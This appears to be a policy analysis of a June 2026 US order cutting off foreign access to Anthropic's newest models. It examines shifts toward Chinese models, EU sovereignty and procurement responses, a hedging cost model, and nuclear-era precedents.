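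The Financial Times headline is about a different problem: Fable 5 had trouble attracting users later in the summer. This is hard to blame on the order alone. *Quantitative Analysis* lists the terms on which the model came back: some coding work went to Opus 4.8, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after July 7 they had to buy credits. Any of these terms, or the price, may have put off users who stayed away in August.

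OpenRouter handles a small part of the market. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its annualised revenue in July at $140 million, from a fee of about 5% on customers' spending. Customers were therefore spending roughly $2.8 billion a year through it, less than 3% of the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Large companies tend to bypass OpenRouter and buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider.

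OpenRouter's users also change models often. In November, 84% of its tokens went to models less than three months old, according to *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (Zhang, 2026), an account of the marketplace's annual study. People who switch models every few months will react to a cutoff faster than a bank with a three-year contract, and they will also come back faster. OpenRouter is therefore useful for detecting immediate substitution but not for estimating how much of the wider market would switch.

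### Chinese models were gaining before June

Chinese models had been gaining share on OpenRouter for months when Lutnick sent his letter. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported their lead in February. In April, Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight developers' share of the tokens it tracked had grown from almost nothing to more than half in twelve months. By late November, Chinese models had led the weekly ranking for 30 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The streak therefore began around the start of May, about six weeks before the order.

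American companies also turned to Chinese models, even though Washington was not threatening to exclude them. According to a CNBC report excerpted by Human Progress, US companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week from February 8, peaking at 46%. The average for the previous twelve months was 11%.

Later figures are higher. Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60% in July, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports in *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* that the share was 63% in the first week of July and about 58% in mid-July, and that it had tripled since mid-January.

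The reports may define a US company or a Chinese model differently, but if they measure the same thing, Chinese models' share among American companies rose by more than ten points around the end of June. That would be the best sign of a delayed reaction in the OpenRouter data. But the highest week came just after Fable 5 returned, when GLM-5.2 was two weeks old, and the share had been climbing since January fast enough to pass 50% during the summer anyway.

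Price explains most of this better than politics does. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenRouter analyst Justin Summerville put the open Chinese models at 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. Lindy, an American AI assistant startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level coding work to Moonshot's Kimi.

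Around the time of the cutoff, several American AI companies were also replacing flat subscriptions with charges per token, so customers could see what each task cost. Hwang reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta capped their staff's AI use or steered it to cheaper models. In a chart of OpenRouter tokens, any of those decisions would look like a response to the June order.

Companies can use a Chinese model without buying from a Chinese company. Many American startups pay US hosting firms to run the open weights, partly to keep their data in the country, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Zhang reports that fifty providers offered one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in the autumn. In these cases the Chinese developer gains users and engineers who know its tools, but much of the income goes to whoever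 owns the servers. This evidence supports the fear that a cutoff would spread Chinese labs' software more than the fear that it would finance those labs.

The trend continued after June and began to spread to more valuable work. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Chinese companies accounted for 83% of open-weight tokens over the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending.

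In programming, though, spending shifted too. Zhang reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter spending on coding fell from 76% in January to 39% in November, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together had 34%, up from 4% a year earlier. This is real substitution in the kind of work Anthropic depends on. Fear of another cutoff may have contributed, but the published January and November figures can't show how much, because the June order, several price cuts and many new models all came between them.

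In the week of November 2, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received nearly 39% of requests in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, but a much smaller share of tokens. Mistral, the main European alternative, had 2.3%. Customers on this marketplace who wanted a non-American model overwhelmingly chose a Chinese one.

### European companies that use several suppliers

The June order was supposed to have alarmed companies outside the United States, but OpenRouter's figures do not show those companies separately. The evidence on them consists of interviews and a German survey.

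Reuters spoke to executives at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, the week after the order, and 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026) summarises what they said. Siemens, the German industrial group, was running DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and other American and European models. Renault worked with Google, Microsoft and Mistral and also used DeepSeek. The telecoms company Orange said the restrictions on Anthropic showed that Europe needs AI services that it controls and that nobody else can switch off.

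These companies were hedging, but Siemens and Renault must have set most of this up before June 12, for other reasons, because an industrial group does not approve, install and test half a dozen models in a week. Renault's spokesman cited the company's sharply rising token costs as one reason, and Orange's managers expected to be obsessed with the cost per token for the rest of the year. The order gave these companies another reason to keep an arrangement they already had.

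Several executives were wary of Europe replacing American AI. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' digital industries business, said people often confuse sovereignty with economic self-sufficiency, and he thought self-sufficiency was the wrong path. The software companies SAP and Sopra Steria also preferred having several suppliers to isolation.

Octave Klaba, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, conceded that Europe was not doing especially well in open models, where Chinese developers now dominate. A European firm that wants an open model so that nobody can switch it off therefore often uses a Chinese one. Orange did not consider Chinese models a security problem as long as it ran them on its own machines, and compared this to buying a painting in China and taking it home.

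The interviews were with large firms at a technology fair, some of which sell the alternatives they recommended. OVHcloud rents out servers, and ChapsVision sells data-analysis software, which it markets partly on its independence from foreign suppliers. The interviews are good evidence that these firms disliked the order, but weak evidence of how European business as a whole behaved.

In September, however, *KI aus China?* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reported that German companies hardly use Chinese AI applications and that American suppliers are extending their lead. This is the closest thing to a general test of switching in an allied country, and it came three months after an order that cut off Germans along with everyone else. If many German firms had left American AI because of the order, Bitkom should not have found the American lead growing.

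The finding may be consistent with the interviews. Bitkom asked about "applications", which suggests finished products such as DeepSeek's chat service. A manager whose engineers have built Qwen into the company's own software and run it on the company's own servers may well not think of it as a Chinese application. If respondents understood the question that way, the survey would have missed the kind of use that Siemens described, which a government cannot cut off.

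A survey of companies also counts each firm equally, whereas a few very heavy users dominate a token count. Most German companies that use AI probably want an assistant for text and office work and get it from an American product they already pay for. They could keep using that product while a small number of software firms sent most of their tokens to DeepSeek.

### Chinese users lost access in 2024 and 2025

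The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had already cut off Chinese customers, by their own choice rather than on orders from Washington. OpenAI never officially served China, but many developers there reached its models through intermediaries, and in July 2024 it began to block their traffic. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they were based, including Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups.

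Chinese suppliers responded within days. In 2024 Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) offered developers who were losing access to OpenAI free tokens and help switching. Zhipu made a similar offer to Claude users in 2025. It made the same pitch a third time in June 2026, when it advertised GLM-5.2 as a model nobody could withdraw.

It is unclear how many customers accepted these offers, and some Chinese users kept their access. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its own cloud service after July 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, as Gordon notes. Distillation would hardly be possible without some form of access to the models.

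These cutoffs come closer than the June order to testing the effects of a lasting restriction. Chinese customers had no date for access to return, and no other American company would openly serve them. They could turn to several domestic suppliers that spoke their language and wanted their business. Chinese developers have since become much stronger, and a captive home market must have helped. But they also had state support, ample engineering talent and, because of the chip controls, a strong reason to build models that need less computing power. Nobody can say how much of their progress came from Chinese customers losing access to Claude and ChatGPT.

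The comparison also applies poorly to allies. Unlike Chinese companies, a German or Japanese company that permanently lost access to American models would have to choose between far weaker domestic suppliers and a Chinese model.

### Data that would settle the question

Most of the missing figures exist in company records. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know which country each business customer pays from. OpenRouter must know this too, at least roughly, since it can report what American companies use. With weekly spending by country from March to September, an analyst could compare American and foreign customers much more precisely, by matching customers of similar size who had used Chinese models to a similar extent before June.

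Marketplaces such as OpenRouter and Vercel could also track the individual customers who used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12. They could see whether those customers sent the same work back to Opus 4.8, to OpenAI or to a Chinese model on June 13, and who returned in July. Comparing them with similar customers who had stayed on Opus 4.8 would separate the effect of the cutoff from that of GLM-5.2's release, because the release reached both groups but only the Fable 5 users lost access to a model. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who try a new model in its first three days are keener than most to try the next one.

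Measuring hedging requires other records, such as the length of new contracts, clauses that let a customer leave if a government cuts off access, and the number of applications with a fallback model set up. The marketplace figures also leave out open-weight models that companies run on their own servers. Download counts are a poor measure of that use, because one download can serve a whole company and thousands of others may never be used. In a survey like Bitkom's, firms could report which models they run on their own machines, when they installed them and why. Running that survey in Germany, Japan and the United States at the same time would measure the effect of the June order better than another year of token rankings.

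## What allied governments did

Governments can condemn a cutoff the same day, but they need a budget to fund computing capacity and often a new law to change what public bodies may buy. Only these slower steps can make a country less dependent on American models. The European Union reacted most visibly in June 2026, partly because the European Commission had published a plan for "technological sovereignty" nine days before the order.

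### Protests in public, requests to Washington

On June 15, the Monday after the order, the European Commission was still working out what the order meant for European users. It warned that US controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", as quoted in an article for the think tank CEPA. The Commission had been making that argument for some time.

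The European Parliament debated technological sovereignty the next day. Renew Europe, the liberal group that had asked for the debate, condemned President Trump's decision in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026) and called for faster investment in research and computing. Aura Salla, an MEP who used to work for Meta, wanted to reserve Europe's data and market for European technology and to "build our own frontier AI". MEPs from across the parties welcomed the Commission's plan but pressed for enough money and consistent implementation, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour.

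In the same session, Parliament also approved the laws that carry out the EU's tariff promises to the United States (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026, *Plenary round-up*). Those laws let the Commission suspend the tariff concessions if the United States breaks its side of the trade deal. Parliament does not seem to have tied its approval to the return of the Anthropic models.

Beyond the speeches, governments mostly tried to regain access to the American models. The Commission discussed access with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Downing Street asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been discussing use of Mythos with Anthropic days earlier. The Next Web also lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, so it is unclear whether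 the agency had started using the model. European officials wanted Mythos to defend networks and had nothing comparable to replace it.

French leaders urged the government to speed up its support for Mistral. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, proposed a fuller programme that month in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked for a European preference in public purchasing, a share of Europe's public supercomputers for frontier research, and a campaign to recruit foreign developers affected by the US restrictions. The council thought a large or lasting shutdown of ordinary office software or cloud hosting unlikely. But it warned that hosting American services in data centres in France would not stop Washington from switching them off, which weakens the case for counting new American data centres as a gain in independence.

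White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that members of the European Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic in July about American control over access. The company could explain what had happened but could not promise that Washington would not do it again.

### Money the EU had planned before the cutoff

The European Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3 (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). It had postponed the package several times. In early May, the package was due on May 27, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels*. The cutoff therefore cannot have caused any part of the package, though it gave supporters a vivid example to use in the debate.

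The package contains two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with strategies for open-source software and for the use of AI in energy. Its sums are very large:

- data centres: €200 billion by 2036;
- chips: €120 billion on top of earlier funding;
- cloud services, AI and very large computing centres: €100 billion;
- open-source software: €2 billion, spread over seven years.

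Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of these are "mobilisation targets". The Commission hopes to put in some public money and attract the rest from private investors. Its main instrument would be a fund in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, so much of the public share could not arrive until well over a year after the cutoff.

The nearest thing to new capacity is the plan for AI "gigafactories", computing centres big enough to train frontier models. The plan also predates June, since Commission president von der Leyen was already promoting gigafactories in her September 2025 State of the Union speech. On July 30, 2026, seven weeks after the cutoff, the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. Each would hold at least 100,000 advanced chips and have about four times the power of the largest data centre now running in the EU, according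 to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). Together they would more than double the EU's computing power for AI.

*EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the offer as €10 billion of public funding. Stan is more cautious, writing that the EU and its member states would supply that €10 billion, private investors would have to find another €20 billion, and only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened. A finished gigafactory would protect its users against an order like the one Anthropic received, but it would still depend on the US government for its American chips.

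### What public bodies may buy

Governments are big customers and could move demand to European suppliers without building anything. The French AI and Digital Council thought the EU was least ambitious on demand. It credited the Commission with serious work on the supply of chips and data centres, and wanted comparable measures to make governments and large companies buy what Europeans produce.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would partly do that. It would grade cloud services on four "assurance levels" of independence from foreign control, and public bodies would assess their risks and buy accordingly. Elisabeth Grossmann, a Socialist member of Parliament, welcomed the preference it gives European cloud services in sensitive contracts. Alexandra Geese, a Green, complained that the package lacks clear rules favouring European products in public tenders.

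Geese's criticism looks better founded. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a legal analysis written with Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, concludes that the proposal would probably preserve the status quo. The proposal treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem, and its stricter rules can apply only to contracts that bear on "the preservation of public order". Much government work, such as summarising documents or answering letters, would be hard to describe in those terms.

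The proposal was also still going through the legislative process on November 18, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Several European organisations supported it, while other groups, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory. The Commission had made the same complaint about the American order in June. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of Parliament were still pressing for less reliance on foreign cloud companies a week before November 18. So five months after the cutoff, the EU had not changed the rules for how European ministries choose their AI suppliers.

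### Whether Europe should build its own frontier model

On September 16, three months after the cutoff, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it. A year earlier she had called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). She now stressed using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. She also wanted to bring the leading American developers together to discuss slowing the most dangerous work.

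After the June speeches, people had expected nearly the opposite. The statement is consistent with the sovereignty package, which is mainly about chips, data centres and cloud services, because a country can want control of those while renting its best models from abroad. But if the cutoff had convinced the Commission that Europe needed its own frontier model, its president would hardly have announced that autumn that Europe could do without one.

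Max Junestrand, who founded the Swedish legal software company Legora, takes the same side. According to *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026), he thinks a competitive European frontier laboratory is unrealistic and sees Europe's opportunity in applications that run on models bought from others. Adoption leaves a lot of room for gains, since only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, according to an essay on the dispute from the Chinese site Huxiu.

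Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, answered on October 15 with an essay called "Build or surrender". He argued that Europe had made this mistake before, when it built applications for the internet and left the platforms to others, and that it now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. AI would be worse, in his view, because nobody owns the internet's open protocols, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw a version. He cited the June cutoff as a decision made outside Europe for reasons that had nothing to do with Europe. A few days later he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

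Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, supported him with an example from software engineering. Companies now spend on AI models some of the money they used to spend on engineers' salaries. If the models are American, money that once paid people in Europe goes to the United States.

The €260 billion covers cloud services and software of every kind, so a European frontier model would recover only a small part of it. The figure is more useful as a warning about how expensive dependence can become once customers have built everything on someone else's product. Both sides also have a business interest in their answer, as Cornelißen notes. Mistral sells models and is raising capital to train more, and Legora buys them.

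The objection to Mensch is mostly about money. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, points to an American company that is spending more than Germany's $114 billion defence budget, offers star researchers over $100 million, and is still failing to catch up with the leaders. The description fits Meta, which planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune. All seven gigafactories would cost about $34 billion at the exchange rate the Associated Press used, less than a quarter of Meta's figure for one year, and that total includes private money that nobody has yet promised. Some of Meta's money goes into computers for its social networks and advertising, but even a much smaller figure for AI alone would exceed the EU's plan.

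Europe's record with state-backed technology projects is also discouraging. According to Silicon Continent, France and Germany set out in 2005 to build Quaero, a rival to Google, but they disagreed and Germany left to start its own project, Theseus. Both projects had ended by 2013. An opinion piece from VUB, a university in Brussels, calls a competitive European model "simply impossible", chiefly because the best models now help to improve themselves.

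These objections are strong against a European attempt to match the best American model, but weaker against the more modest aim of having something usable when access fails. An article in Lawfare, written before the cutoff, calls this "AI latency", by analogy with countries that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but have chosen not to. Europe would keep the engineers, computers and institutions needed to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis, and work with open-weight models in the meantime. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, commented similarly on von der Leyen's speech that Europe does not have to win the race to build bigger models, but needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any advantage it gains in using them.

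Latency, meaning keeping the ability to train large models in reserve, would cost far less than racing Anthropic or OpenAI, but it works only if the engineers stay. People learn to train large models by training them, and few of the best engineers will spend years in Europe maintaining a capacity that their government hopes never to use. A company like Mistral, with paying customers and new models to train, may be the only practical way to keep them there, even if it never catches up.

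Von der Leyen and Junestrand need an answer for what happens if foreign suppliers stop selling. The June order was too short and too narrow to test this. According to *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026), Mensch warned in November that European companies could lose the best models from both the United States and China if governments come to treat AI as a weapon of war. Europeans could keep using Chinese models they had already downloaded, so a Chinese restriction would hurt only gradually, as those models fell behind newer ones.

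### Mistral's position

Mistral is the only European company with a serious claim to be near the frontier. Investors valued it at €21 billion in September 2026, and it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. On October 6 it announced Mistral Large 4, which it promotes as the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026).

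With that claim, Mistral concedes that the best Chinese open-weight models are better than its own. Those models trail the best American ones by three to six months, according to estimates cited in Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race*. In June, Barczentewicz estimated in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was five to six months behind Fable 5. By Mistral's own ranking, then, a customer who insists on a European model gives up more capability than one who accepts a Chinese model. The ranking doesn't show how much more, since Mistral could be a few weeks or most of a year behind the Chinese models.

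The loss in capability may be acceptable for some work. Mistral says that Large 4 has advanced coding and cyber-defence abilities and can run on an organisation's own machines (Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026)). European agencies wanted Mythos for cyber defence, so even a weaker model that no foreign government can withdraw would have been useful to them on June 13.

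Mistral's customers still depend on Mistral. On October 26, Cornelißen observed that the company had promised the weights of Large 4 by the end of the month but had not yet published them or a licence. Mistral released the model for download three days later. The delay was short and harmless, but Cornelißen argues that a firm in Cologne relies on somebody else's product whether the model comes from Paris or San Francisco. The firm does gain a supplier under EU law, which helps a great deal against an order from Washington but very little against a price rise.

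Mistral also faces competition from the Chinese models. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer recently switched to Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs. This is a single, second-hand case, but it fits the pattern of customers changing models mostly because of price. Mistral now offers its customers GLM alongside its own models.

### Chinese models on European servers

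Like Siemens and Renault, some European public institutions already use Chinese open-weight models. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) lists examples. Göttingen's university computing centre offers researchers and students DeepSeek and six versions of Qwen through an AI service funded by the German federal research ministry. The universities of Mainz and Heidelberg and the Czech public research network offer Qwen, GLM or Kimi. The University of Potsdam added DeepSeek to its AI service in February 2025, sixteen months before the cutoff.

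Commercial hosts sell the same models, often as a "sovereign" alternative to American services. These hosts include OVHcloud and Scaleway in France, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom in Germany, and Italy's Regolo, which advertises a "DeepSeek European sovereign API".

Governments' early worries about Chinese AI were about data. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's own chat service in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices the following month, because users' information went to servers in China. Running the weights in Europe solves that problem but doesn't change what the model learned in training.

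In October 2026, Mendès France put questions on subjects sensitive for Beijing, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, to models offered by European suppliers. He asked them in French, English and Chinese and collected 4,409 answers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, accessed through OVHcloud, repeated the Chinese government's position or refused to answer about two-thirds of the time. It did so more often in English (77%) than in French (44%). GLM, accessed through Mistral, did so in 64% of its answers in Chinese and 47% in English.

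Buying a European model did not always avoid the problem. When asked in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium denied that they exist or simply answered "no" 69 times out of 70, though it never did so in French or English. Portugal's state model, Amália, answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions on subjects such as the camps and the shootings of June 1989, while EuroLLM, the European model it was built from, never did. Amália's developers had used DeepSeek to generate some of its safety training data and an Alibaba tool to filter it, so the Chinese models are the likely source of these answers. Confirming this would require retraining Amália without that data.

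These percentages apply only to questions chosen to provoke censorship. A hospital that uses Qwen to sort appointment requests may never encounter it, but a school or a broadcaster easily could. The security evidence concerns a more ordinary task, writing code. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that 27% of the code DeepSeek wrote was insecure when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% when it did not. The difference is worrying because a programmer would have no reason to expect it. But 19% is also poor, and a company that checks all AI-written code for flaws would catch many of the extra ones.

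American politicians have pursued the matter further than European ones. Two House committees questioned Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor in April 2026 about their use of Chinese models, and House committees questioned DoorDash in July. In September the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, withdrew a search tool built on Qwen the same day users pointed out that it used the model. Mendès France finds Europe apathetic by comparison. None of the European hosts he checked warns customers about political bias, and only one of the services he names, the Swiss company Infomaniak, says it tries to correct for it.

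The Cloud and AI Development Act may not reduce dependence on foreign model developers, because its assurance levels grade cloud services. A European provider that runs Qwen in Frankfurt could satisfy a rule about who controls the servers while its customers still depend on Alibaba for the model and later improvements. Licences can add to that dependence. Cornelißen notes that Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash come with conditions that their developers can change in the next version.

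### National projects outside the EU

Other allies and partners had started programmes of their own before June 2026, mostly much smaller than the EU's:

- Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion, about $1.5 billion, for AI computing.
- India's cabinet approved roughly $1.25 billion over five years in March 2024, and the government later chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model.
- Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in July 2025, and gave a new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million.
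- South Korea picked five teams in August 2025 to compete for about 530 billion won, or $390 million, in support for home-built models.
- Japan was planning about ¥1 trillion, over $6 billion, across five years when 2025 ended.

These sums total around $10 billion, most of it spread over several years. That is about 7% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI computer when it opened, has about a twentieth as many chips as a single EU gigafactory is meant to hold. None of these governments could expect to match a frontier model at that scale, but they could pay for models that handle the national language well, researchers who understand how such systems work, and computers that universities and start-ups can use.

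South Korea has been the strictest about what counts as home-built. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the competition after finding that Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Portugal, by contrast, accepted help from DeepSeek for a state model with a budget of up to €7 million. The Korean rule gives the country more control over the resulting model, but it makes teams pay to develop components they could have downloaded for free.

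All five programmes predate the order, so they are not evidence that the cutoff pushed allies to build their own models. Seeking a national model was already common policy, for reasons that included language, industrial ambition and worries about American and Chinese dominance. Only a clear increase in these budgets after June, beyond what each government had already planned, would suggest that the cutoff had an effect.

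### Use, capacity and plans

No allied government is known to have moved its own work from American to other models because of the June order. Most of the institutions that run Chinese models are universities and research networks. Potsdam began running them long before the cutoff, and universities have an ordinary reason to want a free model on their own machines. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir in September that the EU was taking digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but had not managed to reduce its dependence.

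The order has also not produced new computing capacity so far. In July, the gigafactories were still at the bidding stage and most of their funding had not been secured. The Commission had intended to build them anyway. The cutoff may have helped the call for bids go out on time or made member states more willing to contribute, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

Plans have changed more, though in different directions. Politicians who already wanted European technology gained an argument that voters could easily understand, while von der Leyen's Commission moved away from the idea that Europe must build the best models itself. This reaction is smaller than opponents of withholding predicted in June, and it may also be slow. If Parliament strengthens the procurement rules and the next EU budget pays for the gigafactories, public-sector demand could begin to move to European suppliers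 around 2028. Until then, European ministries would be about as exposed to a second order from Washington as they were to the first.

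## When a restricted customer switches supplier

A customer who fears a cutoff can rely on the leading supplier anyway, hedge by keeping a substitute ready, or switch to the substitute now. The calculation below shows when each choice makes sense, using illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Relying, hedging and leaving

The calculation covers one year and uses five quantities:

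- g, the extra value of the leading model over the substitute, after allowing for price;
- p, the cutoff risk;
- L, the disruption if a cutoff catches the customer unprepared;
- h, the cost of keeping the substitute ready;
- s, the cost of switching to it.

In this model, the substitute's own value is zero. A customer who relies on the leader gains g if access continues and loses L if it ends. A customer who hedges pays h in either case, gains g if access continues, and switches to the substitute without disruption if it ends. A customer who leaves pays s and is no longer affected by what the leader does.

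Suppose p is 0.1, L is 60 and h is 3. The first customer below gets far more from the leading model than from the substitute, and the second gets only a little more.

| Choice | Value | Large gap (g = 20, s = 5) | Small gap (g = 2, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | (1 − p)g − pL | 12 | −4.2 |
| Hedge | (1 − p)g − h | 15 | −1.2 |
| Leave | −s | −5 | −1 |

Customers facing the same risk of a cutoff will hedge if their supplier is far ahead of the alternatives, but switch if the gap is small.

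Both customers stop relying solely on the leader at a risk of about 5%. The customer with the small gap leaves at just under 5%, without hedging first. The other starts hedging above 5%, because hedging beats relying once pL is greater than h. It would leave only if the risk passed 90%, even with a switching cost of only 1.

Switching costs matter as well as the gap. If the second customer had to pay 5 to switch, hedging would be the better choice. Leaving is better only if the cost of keeping the substitute ready exceeds the cost of adopting it by more than the value lost by giving up the better model. But a customer usually pays the switching cost once and the cost of staying ready every year. A switching cost of 5 spread over five years is 1 a year, so customers who plan far ahead should be more willing to leave.

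L depends on how much a customer has built on the model. For most customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026, L must have been small. If L were 10 instead of 60, hedging would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 30%.

The calculation leaves out alliance ties. A government that depends on American troops may keep buying American technology for reasons that a company would not consider, and another may fund a domestic supplier that none of its companies would choose. The calculation also leaves out how customers revise their estimates of the risk. With these numbers, a customer who put the risk at 2% in May had no reason to hedge, but the same customer might well have put it at 10% in July.

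The calculation's most serious omission is that a substitute can improve because people use it. Customers bring it revenue, and their engineers learn its tools and fix its faults. A customer might hedge when g is 20, help the substitute improve, and leave some years later when g has fallen to 2. The calculation also assumes that a substitute exists. In several earlier cases where the United States restricted friendly countries, their governments had to build one first.

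### Nuclear cooperation after 1946

British scientists helped the United States build the first atomic bomb. Congress ended the partnership in 1946 when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which barred officials from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. The Act also gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear technology and fuel (Neff and Jacoby, *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, 1979).

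At that time only the United States had the bomb and nobody sold a substitute, so Britain could either build its own or do without. It decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, six years after the Act and seven after the first American test. There are no market shares to compare because there was no market in bombs.

British leaders wanted a bomb for their country's standing and because they feared facing the Soviet Union alone. These motives probably mattered more than the Act, and Britain might have built a bomb even if cooperation had continued. The scientists who came home from Los Alamos already knew much of the design, so a country starting from nothing would probably need longer than the six years Britain took.

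Britain went back to its American supplier after building its own nuclear weapons. In 1958, the year after Britain first tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress allowed the two countries to resume sharing nuclear secrets, and in 1962 Britain agreed to buy American Polaris missiles.

Civilian customers also bought American reactors once they could. Congress relaxed the secrecy rules in 1954, and the United States signed 22 nuclear cooperation agreements in 1955. Britain's first large power reactor started up in 1956, a year before the first large American one. But by the end of the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric had sold 19 reactors abroad, while Neff and Jacoby record British sales only to Japan and Spain. Eight years of secrecy did little lasting harm to the American reactor industry, probably because almost nobody was ready to buy a reactor before 1954.

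### Enriched uranium after 1974

Most power reactors run on uranium that contains about 3% of the isotope U-235, compared with 0.7% in nature. Raising the proportion is called enrichment. The United States had built three huge enrichment plants for its weapons programme. From 1969 to 1979 they met 70% to 100% of demand for enrichment outside the communist countries, according to *Uranium Enrichment* (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), a Congressional Budget Office paper.

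In mid-1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the uranium enrichment plants, stopped taking orders because it had already promised all that they could produce. It had unfilled requests to enrich fuel for reactors with a total capacity of 91,000 megawatts, of which foreign customers accounted for 75,000. The commission signed some more contracts, but most of the customers left without a firm one were foreign. The order books stayed closed for four years. American utilities could not place new orders either, so the halt, like the June 2026 cutoff, affected both Americans and foreigners.

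Foreign customers reacted quickly. In the spring of 1975, David Elliott of the National Security Council staff called the previous summer's events a "debacle" in a memorandum to the deputy national security adviser. He wrote that Brazil was about to sign a multibillion-dollar nuclear deal with Germany because it no longer trusted the United States, and that Britain had cancelled American enrichment contracts and given the work to the Soviet Union. Elliott had reason to pick the worst examples because he wanted the president to make a decision, but these were actual orders, not just complaints.

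European governments began preparing alternatives well before the halt. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain founded the enrichment company Urenco in 1970, and France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1972. European utilities hedged, in the sense used here, by signing Soviet contracts from 1970 while still buying most of their enrichment from the United States. Neff and Jacoby trace these projects to unease about the American monopoly as European companies began to compete with American ones for reactor sales. In 1971 the United States offered to share enrichment technology, but it demanded so much protection for its own sales that the offer made Europeans more suspicious.

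Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, writes that the halt forced foreign governments to build competing plants. But Urenco and Eurodif began before the halt, so it cannot explain their origin. It more likely helped them by making their customers more certain that they needed a second supplier.

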